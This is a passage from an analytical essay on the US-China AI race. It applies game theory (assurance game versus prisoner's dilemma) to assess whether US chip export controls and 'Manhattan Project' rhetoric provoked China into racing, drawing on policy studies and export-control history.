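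If the payoff for racing alone rises from 7 to 12, racing is worth 12 − 9p to Southland. That is more than restraint is worth whatever the value of p, so Southland would race even if it were certain that Northland would hold back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Northland's ban made no difference here, because Southland would have raced without it.

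That conclusion applies only to acts that change what the rival expects. Suppose Southland's payoff for racing alone rose to 12 because Northland's leaders spent years proclaiming that the winner would rule the world, and Southland came to believe them. Northland would then have helped to turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, which is a larger contribution to the race than frightening its neighbour. Jervis also pointed out that a prisoner's dilemma comes to resemble a stag hunt if the players repeat it indefinitely, so an early breach of trust could still matter.

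If the payoff for racing alone is 7 again and the ban covers the advanced chips needed for AI, the shortage lowers Southland's payoff when both race from 3 to 1. Racing is then worth 7 − 6p, and restraint is better while p is below 0.75. The ban still raises p to 0.6, but that is under the threshold, so Southland keeps restraining. The ban makes Southland more suspicious but also reduces what it gains from racing. A more alarming ban that pushed p to 0.8 would start the race despite the shortage.

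If Northland would withhold the chips even if Southland showed restraint, Southland's payoff from mutual restraint might fall from 10 to 8. At 8, the threshold returns to 0.5 and Southland races. Chip denial is thus more likely to restrain a rival if the state that imposes it can credibly promise to lift it in return for restraint.

| Southland's situation | Both restrain | Races alone | Both race | Restrains alone | Southland restrains while p is below |
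|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Racing alone pays more | 10 | 12 | 3 | 0 | Never restrains |
| Chip denial makes a mutual race worse | 10 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Chip denial continues even if both restrain | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restraining alone is less disastrous | 10 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |

The last row reflects Jervis's view that the fear of being exploited, of holding back while the rival does not, drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb believed the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

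### Which game an AI race resembles

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. The case for racing assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both premises for the sake of argument, but argue that they make racing dangerous even for the winner.

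If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would have reason to attack or sabotage an American project before it succeeded. Only a very sudden leap in ability would give such an advantage, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But a sudden leap also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. Whoever ran a system that could overpower foreign armies could probably also overthrow the government at home. A rational state should therefore prefer that nobody builds such a system.

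Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. Their table, read in the usual order, gives 2 to a state that restrains alone and 0 to one that races alone. But their text describes the reverse, since the table's payoffs would make restraint best whatever the rival did. With 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone, a state should restrain unless it is at least 89 per cent sure that its rival is racing. They therefore think inspectors would not have to catch every violation of an agreement, especially as the enormous data centres needed for racing would be easy to spot.

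The 89 per cent threshold depends on the wide gap assumed between the payoffs for mutual restraint (10) and racing alone (2). Katzke and Futerman say that their argument holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. Theirs would still be an assurance game, but a much more fragile one. If racing alone were worth 9.5, a state would race once it thought the chance of its rival racing was more than one-third.

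They also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks that its own superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. Racing seems safer, but only if American restraint would not change the 20 per cent. If visible restraint would lower it to 5 per cent, the United States should hold back.

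*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by researchers at the RAND Corporation, models a race between two countries without fixing the payoffs in advance. The race is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one gets AGI first. The winner receives A and the loser B. At equal speeds each has an even chance of winning, but a country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates wins with a lower probability, x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe.

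A country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c by accelerating while its rival doesn't. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The better chance of winning is then worth 0.2 × 80, or 16. If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 20, each would rather keep the normal pace if the other does, so they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

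Once the rival has accelerated, c no longer affects the decision, because the country bears it either way. Accelerating then gains 16 however large the catastrophe might be, so in every game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country wants to accelerate if it believes that its rival will. Their payoffs also imply that an assurance game can be very unstable. If c is 20, a country should accelerate as soon as it thinks its rival is more than 20 per cent likely to do so, whereas if c is 64 the threshold is 75 per cent. A provocation that would start a race in the first case might therefore not start one in the second.

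According to Abraham and colleagues, the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both governments judge that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, but cooperation can be stable if both judge the reverse. They do not say which game the two countries are playing, though they expect the incentives to favour acceleration until countries find ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the danger.

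The paper also models a race that lasts many rounds, with AGI arriving by chance in one of them. Restraint can then survive even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and that normal development brings greater benefits in the meantime. In one version, each country keeps to the normal pace until the other abandons it, after which both accelerate permanently. A hostile act could therefore end restraint for good if the other country took it for a breach.

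Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a fixed c might be wrong, because two countries racing may be more dangerous than one. If the second country to accelerate adds more than 16 to its own expected losses, it should hold back even while its rival races. It could not then plead necessity on the ground that its rival had left it no choice.

A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a race for AGI compels both powers to compete. On this argument, it is rational to ignore the risk of extinction because everyone shares it, while only the winner gets the prize. This holds for a country whose rival is already racing, as long as joining adds no further risk, but not for a country that would have to start the race. That country incurs the cost of that risk, c, only if it accelerates, and its own share is no smaller because the rest of the world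 is also exposed.

Other models of the race are gloomier than either of these. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeated play worsens the outcome in his model, whereas it can help in Abraham and colleagues' model. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation.

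Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) see the threat of sabotage as stabilizing, because any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. In the worked example, this threat would lower the payoff for racing alone, perhaps from 12 to below 10, and so turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But preparing for sabotage is also the sort of precaution that raises p.

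Which game applies depends largely on how much the winner gains over the loser. According to RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), American security officials imagine a sprint to a finish line when the real contest is a marathon to spread AI through the economy. If so, A − B is small and a state gains little by racing alone. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, define AGI as a sharp break with existing AI.

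*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses how bad it would be to come second. One contributor, James Fearon, doubts that AGI would let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. In his view, the United States and China could each survive losing the race, as in the last row of the table. Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders' beliefs matter as much as the truth, since a government that wrongly fears a disarming strike may still attack to prevent one.

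AI also makes it hard to tell a rival's precautions from its preparations to win. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Glaser explains that for Jervis the dilemma's severity depends partly on whether states can distinguish offensive measures from defensive ones. Meserole pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (2018) that militaries build AI into everything from tanks to logistics, and that nobody knows how they will use it or how powerful it will become. He warned that strict export controls on both sides would intensify the dilemma, because trade gives each country information about what the other can do. But he favoured controls on select hardware, along with channels for sharing information. Katzke and Futerman agree that ordinary AI is hard to police but think a superintelligence project would stand out.

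These models cannot show whether the AI race is an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because each starts from assumed payoffs, but they do show which beliefs support each view. Someone who thinks that a catastrophe is unlikely and that the winner will dominate the world should see a prisoner's dilemma. Trump seems close to this position when he says that whoever wins AI wins and that the risk is less real than people claim. An executive who puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent has much more reason to see an assurance game.

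### Where restraint was available

A state's contribution to an emergency counts against its plea of necessity only if that contribution was substantial. The objection that the state helped start the race therefore has force only if its rival would have held back and the state could have avoided provoking the rival without exposing itself to a comparable danger.

A government cannot escape the objection by arguing that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would race even if the other held back, so the government could not honestly say that it is racing only because of its rival. Its plea would therefore fail whatever its past conduct.

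The plea works best if the two countries have different preferences. Suppose that racing alone is worth 7 to Northland but 12 to Southland. Northland would gladly hold back if Southland did, but Southland will race regardless, so Northland has to race too and its earlier ban is irrelevant. Washington can say that it is Northland and China is Southland, and Beijing can say the reverse. The claims cannot both be true, because each government says it would hold back if the other did. If both are sincere about themselves, both are wrong about their rival, and neither wanted the race.

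Southland's conduct before its rival provoked it is better evidence of whether the provocation led it to race than its conduct afterwards, because a country that had always meant to race would also race after being provoked. Such a country should already have been racing as fast as its means allowed. If Southland would otherwise have shown restraint, its plans, spending or pace should have changed only after the provocation.

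## Chip export controls and China's response

Chip export controls are the US action most likely to have provoked China into racing. They forbid the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to named countries, or require a licence for it. The controls matter because training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, and a few companies outside China dominate the supply. Nvidia designs most of these chips in the United States, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the finest circuits.

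The controls could slow China's AI by denying it chips. They could also provoke China by convincing its officials and investors that American suppliers are unreliable and that China must replace them. Both can happen at once, as they did with Northland's ban.

### Why Washington imposed the controls

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the main export control rule, President Biden's national security adviser said that the United States had used a "sliding scale", on which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

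Sullivan also drew a lesson from the sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could not only keep technology out of the wrong hands but also hurt adversaries and, in time, weaken them on the battlefield. He described China as determined to overtake the United States and willing to spend almost without limit, so in his account the controls responded to an existing Chinese drive.

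Sullivan named no Chinese concession that would end the controls, and the goal of as large a lead as possible can never be fully met. This resembles the case in which Northland withholds chips even if Southland shows restraint, which gives Southland less reason to hold back.

The official reasons for the rule itself were narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, said advanced chips could help China develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and abuse human rights. In April 2023 Sullivan called the measures tailored and denied that they were a technology blockade. He may have meant it, but Chinese officials could not check his intentions, and they could see BIS extending the rules.

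### Four years of rules

American pressure on Chinese technology companies began before 2022. *Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, starts its timeline in May 2019, when the United States added the telecommunications company Huawei to its Entity List. Firms need a licence to sell certain American goods to the foreign organisations on this list. The United States added SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in December 2020. Those measures applied to named companies, whereas the rule of 7 October 2022 restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole.

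| Date | Measure | Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First countrywide rule on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Extension to chips that Nvidia had adapted for China, and to Chinese-owned companies abroad | Tighter |
| December 2024 | New limits on chipmaking equipment and on the fast memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing system, the "diffusion rule", and checks on chip factories | Tighter on paper |
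| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter |
| July–August 2025 | Licences for the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 chip | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for sales to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

Several of the extensions closed gaps in earlier rules. After October 2022, Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of its best chip with its links to other chips slowed to just under the limit. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20 to fit the new limit.

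The diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, was the most ambitious of the chip export controls. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while still letting countries that accepted security conditions buy chips. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025, under Trump, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule.

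Trump's officials then reversed themselves twice over Nvidia's H20 chip. In April 2025 they imposed a licence requirement, which left the company with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). In July they promised to grant the licences. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States wanted to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. This was almost the opposite of Sullivan's reasoning, because keeping those developers dependent meant continuing to sell to them.

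In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect by replacing a presumption of denial for licences with case-by-case review. The rule limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold to American customers, and requires buyers to screen out prohibited remote users.

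By then many Chinese companies no longer needed to import chips to use them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips. Data centres there rented out computing power, and Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently still rent time on them.

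The rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 targets this trade. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, whose combined computing power is more than twice the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters now need licences for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

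BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies using foreign data centres to get round existing restrictions. It noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the government was split. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and had lobbied Congress for a law to change that. According to the National Law Review, it now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited the practice. Chinese companies that relied on the earlier advice therefore have reason to distrust future assurances.

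John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that America's best chips were "not for sale to our foremost enemy" and that the rule would protect the country's lead in the AI race, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). That statement is hard to reconcile with Trump's decision ten months earlier to license the H200 for sale to Chinese buyers.

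### What the controls denied China

The October 2022 rule hurt Chinese chipmakers immediately. TechNode's *Chinese semiconductor firms bear heavy fallout of US chip sanction* (2022) reported that two American toolmakers, KLA and Lam Research, had paused support for machines already installed at Yangtze Memory Technologies, a major Chinese maker of memory chips. *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, from the South Korean state research institute KIEP, reports that China's imports of chipmaking equipment fell by 32.5 per cent. Some of that decline affected factories in China run by the South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix, and Dutch exports to China rose.

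The fall did not last for equipment in general, and the controls succeeded in restricting only advanced machines. SEMI, the industry's trade association, put Chinese spending on chipmaking machines at nearly $50 billion in 2024, a record. Chinese companies were buying machines for older kinds of chip, which the rules mostly allowed, and stocking up in case the rules changed.

Most evidence on companies that lose access to American technology covers the years before 2022. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared Chinese firms that Washington put on the Entity List between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sectors that had similar patent records. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the listings, but afterwards the listed firms applied for 9.9 per cent fewer patents than the others. The gap was 14 per cent when patents were weighted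 by citations.

The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed firms without American partners were, if anything, more likely to apply for patents than before. The most innovative companies in each industry also lost less than the rest. This suggests that the listings did their damage by ending collaboration with Americans, so the United States could do that damage only once.

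Americans withdrew too. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, a 2025 paper based on patent data, estimates that American applicants filed 12 to 40 per cent fewer patents in China in the restricted fields than in others. This is weaker evidence that China lost knowledge, because companies file patents where they expect to sell, and the restrictions had shrunk the Chinese market for American goods.

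Some of the most direct testimony about AI itself comes from DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. He was not seeking investment, so he had little reason to exaggerate. In a December 2025 technical report, the company conceded that its V3.2 model had a narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power.

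DeepSeek's success nevertheless convinced many people that the controls had failed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, a paper from January 2026, cites it as an example of innovation countering restrictions, since the company reportedly rearranged its computations to make up for the H800's slow links. But Nvidia sold the H800 to China legally until the 2023 extension, so DeepSeek's success showed the gaps in the first rule more than it showed what a Chinese company could do without American chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could use them.

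Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative, the Ascend chip. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, but he warned against taking comfort in that figure. Even Huawei's existing stock depended heavily on foreign factories. CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the main processors used in the Ascend 910B, which reached Huawei through intermediaries. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the checks that chip factories must make on their customers.

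Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's AI chips would together supply about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. On these estimates the gap is growing, because Nvidia is improving its chips faster than Huawei can. McGuire favours the controls, and his figures depend on forecasts of how many working chips Chinese factories can make.

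The gap between AI models is much smaller. In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Trump estimated the gap at about a year in November. Chinese companies stay this close with so few Chinese-made chips partly because they rent, stockpile and smuggle American ones and use computing power sparingly. They can also train their models on the output of American ones.

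Neither gap directly measures what the controls achieved. Epoch's series starts in 2023, after the first rule took effect, so it has no earlier lag for comparison. If Chinese developers had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips, they might have been two months behind, or not behind at all. But Liang's complaint, DeepSeek's own technical report and the demand for rented chips in Southeast Asia all suggest that the controls slowed China down.

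### What the controls provoked

A much older American rule offers the clearest test of whether export controls can make the target more inventive. In 2007 BIS began requiring licences for certain goods with both civilian and military uses if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they would serve a military purpose in China. It had proposed covering 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had been importing the restricted products with those that had been importing only the ones BIS dropped.

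The rule achieved its immediate purpose. Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent of their earlier average. Their imports of the same goods from the whole world fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. But these firms raised their research and development spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. The increase came mostly from firms not owned by the state, which suggests that commercial need drove it more than government orders.

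Chinese suppliers to the affected firms responded even more strongly. Their patent applications in the restricted technologies rose by 361 per cent, while their other patenting hardly changed. A Chinese toolmaker now had customers who could no longer buy from its American competitor.

One possible objection to this comparison is that BIS chose which products to restrict mainly for their military value, and Beijing may have been promoting the same industries for the same reason. Liu and colleagues' main comparison adjusts for conditions in each county and year and for each firm's earlier growth and research, but not for changes in each industry. They also tested it with other statistical methods. Patents are also an imperfect measure of ability.

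Liu and colleagues seem to contradict Cao and colleagues, who found that sanctions reduced patenting, but the two studies examined rules that worked differently. The 2007 rule took away goods, which left firms with their engineers and a reason to find substitutes. The Entity List also cut firms off from their American research partners. The two studies agree about suppliers, because Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patenting in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones.

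After October 2022, Chinese buyers reacted as the 2007 evidence would predict. Within days, Caixin's *Export Curbs Will Weigh on U.S. Firms* (2022) forecast that Chinese customers would look for more reliable suppliers. According to Sixth Tone, an investor at a state-owned fund told Caixin that even companies outside the controls should consider more domestic or non-American equipment to reduce the risk of future sanctions. Those companies had lost nothing yet, so denial cannot explain their behaviour. Like Southland, they were acting on a changed estimate of what the United States might do next.

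The Inquirer's *China faces its 'Sputnik' moment* reported that business had slowed dramatically at foreign toolmakers serving Chinese customers, which gave Chinese rivals an opening. Private investors then backed Chinese chip companies. Moore Threads, a Beijing chip designer that Washington put on the Entity List in 2023, raised 8 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock market in December 2025, and its shares ended their first day at more than five times the offer price.

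State money is harder to interpret, because Beijing was funding a chip industry long before 2022. Its main vehicle, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in May 2024. The second round was already almost half as large again as the first. The third is also set to run for 15 years, against ten for the earlier rounds, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

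ChinaTalk's *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations* quotes a Reuters report that China was planning a package of more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion) for its chip industry. The report came out in December 2022, two months after the American rule, and its sources called the package a major step towards self-sufficiency. Beijing never announced a single package on that scale, so the report is evidence that officials were alarmed, but not that the money was spent.

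China's attempt to build its own advanced lithography machines has followed a similar pattern. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the smallest circuits, and only ASML sells machines that do it. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in Shenzhen early that year. The machine generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government aimed to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

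Reuters called the prototype the result of a six-year effort, which would have begun around 2019, so the October 2022 rule cannot have started it. But American officials began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to China, and that earlier pressure may have prompted the effort.

The controls may also have changed how Chinese companies distribute their AI. Jin and colleagues tracked how often developers forked projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website, around major American policy announcements. To fork a project is to copy it in order to modify it. Weekly forks of projects related to large language models rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among Americans. The difference is about one extra copy of each project every seven or eight weeks, and it was largest after rules that directly limited computing power. Chinese researchers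 also turned towards methods that use fewer chips.

Jin and colleagues present this as an association. Both governments had encouraged open-source AI before the controls, and a company may release its models openly just to win users from a better-known American rival.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the October rule, makes all the Chinese evidence since 2022 harder to interpret. Any government or investor interested in AI would have spent more after the release even without the controls, so a rise in Chinese spending from 2023 could be a response to either event. This is less of a problem for the 2007 comparison or for the investor who advised avoiding American equipment.

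### Did the controls backfire?

Paul Triolo, an American consultant on Chinese technology policy, has argued in detail, including in a 2024 essay for the journal *American Affairs*, that the controls helped China's chip toolmakers. Before the controls, Chinese chipmakers wanted the best machines, which were foreign, and had little reason to risk a production line on a local one. Chinese toolmakers therefore could not get the practice they needed to improve. By cutting off foreign machines, Washington gave them that practice. Companies that had been rivals began to develop equipment together, with Huawei coordinating.

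*US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, also argues that American pressure appears to be speeding up Chinese innovation while depriving American firms of revenue they need to stay ahead. Abiri cites a January 2025 Brookings Institution article suggesting that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by making engineers use computing power more efficiently.

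Crosignani, Silva and colleagues, in a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that American suppliers of the Chinese firms under export controls lost $130 billion in market value, along with some profits and jobs. It is less clear that these losses weakened American research. A CSIS study that Abiri also cites examined thirty firms and found no harm to their innovation.

McGuire and other defenders of the controls reply that China was already trying to replace foreign chips as fast as it could, so the controls could not have made it try harder. Beijing founded the Big Fund in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan of the following year set targets for self-sufficiency in chips. Chinese factories still cannot make chips in anything like the quantity or quality that Nvidia can buy from TSMC.

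CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* responds to Triolo's point about toolmakers. Chinese companies came to lead the world in machines for making solar cells without any foreign embargo to spur them. One of them, Naura, also makes machines for computer chips, where it is much further behind. The study attributes the difference mainly to how hard chipmaking equipment is to build. Selling to China and working with Chinese firms can also produce competitors. The study notes that Tesla's partnerships with local suppliers helped create the Chinese electric car industry.

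McGuire's reply does not account for American pressure before October 2022. In April 2018, Washington nearly bankrupted the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE by cutting off its American parts, and CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* dates the turning point in Beijing's thinking to between 2018 and 2022. Chinese policies from 2019 therefore came before the chip controls but after American pressure had begun. Only the plans of 2014 and 2015 clearly came before that pressure. They show that Beijing wanted its own chip industry, but not that Chinese companies, which are the subject of Triolo's argument, would have bought its products while better foreign ones were for sale.

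Both sides may be right over different periods. Denying China chips has an immediate effect, while a new chip industry takes a decade or more to build. The January 2026 paper on Nvidia's chips argues that controls make computing power more costly for a rival in the short term but finds little evidence that any resulting gap lasts. Whether the controls are worthwhile therefore depends on when AI becomes powerful enough for a lead to matter. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 should welcome a few years of chip shortages in China, but someone who expects it in the 2040s should worry more that China will no longer need TSMC or ASML.

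### A more capable China or a more determined one

The controls could have contributed to two dangers. They could have made China more capable, so that it is closer to overtaking the United States than it would otherwise have been. Or they could have made China more determined to race, so that it would now refuse restraint it might once have accepted.

There is little sign of the first danger so far. Chinese developers are short of chips, Huawei cannot meet their needs, and without the controls China would almost certainly have more computing power in 2026. If Trump pleads that China might take the lead, the controls have probably made that less likely for now. The danger could still grow in the 2030s if Chinese lithography succeeds, but a plea made in 2026 cannot rely on that possibility.

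The evidence of Chinese determination is stronger, but most of it concerns chips. Chinese officials and investors clearly became more eager to do without American suppliers. In April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that China must achieve self-reliance in AI and master core technologies such as high-end chips. In the same speech he warned of unprecedented risks from AI and called for it to be safe and controllable. A government can want to make its own chips so that other countries can't cut off its supply, without wanting to build superintelligence first or skip safety tests.

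In July 2025, soon after the Trump administration relaxed the controls by agreeing to license Nvidia's H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, the regulator told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. Beijing was apparently willing to slow its own AI companies to give its chipmakers customers, whereas a government set on winning an AI race quickly would have wanted the Nvidia chips.

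The old trade in H20 chips did not recover after Washington blocked sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. This is evidence against a headlong Chinese race, at least in 2025, but it also suggests that some of the damage from the controls is hard to undo. Besides denying China chips, the controls gave Chinese buyers a reason to pay for a worse local product, because they had seen Washington cut off the supply.

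The November 2026 rule leaves China with fewer chips to race with, but it could also do harm by making an agreement to slow down harder to reach. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called it "typical economic coercion" and contrary to the common understandings between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said that it departed from the consensus the two presidents had reached, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Both ministries have said such things for years, and the commerce ministry also asked for more consultation. But the rule came less than two months after Trump and Xi had agreed to talk about AI, so Chinese officials may now doubt that an American promise would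 survive the next rule.

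## American calls for a national AI project and the language of a race

Chinese officials judge American promises partly by what Americans say they want from AI, and since 2024 many prominent Americans have said they want to win. A few have called for a national project like the Manhattan Project. Many more describe AI development as a race that one nation will win. This talk, unlike a chip ban, takes nothing away from China, but it could still have contributed to the danger that the United States now cites in pleading necessity, by alarming Beijing or by changing what Washington was willing to do.

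### From an essay to an executive order

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay on where AI was heading. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that superintelligence would follow soon after. He expected the US government to take charge of developing it by 2027 or 2028, and he wanted it to, because he believed superintelligence would bring "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", as Katzke and Futerman quote him. He also predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the technology's importance, and he called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply to beat China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he soon launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies,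 chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He therefore profits if governments and companies act on his forecast, though that does not make it wrong.

That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave the idea official backing. Its top recommendation was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It also wanted the government to offer leading AI companies multiyear contracts, and the defence secretary to give their supplies the highest priority. The same day, Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence behind the proposal threadbare.

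Congress created no such programme. A month later, Katzke and Futerman wrote that the idea was gaining influence in American politics but had not yet much affected military or industrial policy. Most politicians still wanted to keep a general technological lead over China, which is a different aim from building superintelligence first.

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and opened it by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* likens this to the Cold War contests over space and nuclear weapons, with a single finish line and a single victor. The plan promised faster construction of data centres, more government purchases of AI, especially for the military, and fewer regulations, but it did not propose a crash programme to build AGI. As International Center for Law & Economics'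 *The AI Race Isn’t Real* notes, the administration also wanted to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from federal safety guidelines. The plan also supported research into how AI systems work and tests of the most advanced ones for national security risks.

Several of Trump's advisers did not believe that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", Transformer reports. David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. The previous administration had talked of a race to reach AGI first. Trump's administration still talked of a race, but used the word to mean selling American chips and software abroad. It even resumed sales of some Nvidia chips to China, which annoyed national security experts in Washington,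 according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to build a computing platform, train AI models on the government's scientific data and use them to speed up research in fields such as nuclear fusion, new materials and biotechnology. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem. Trump repeated in the order that America was in a race for global technology dominance, but it did not require anyone to build AGI.

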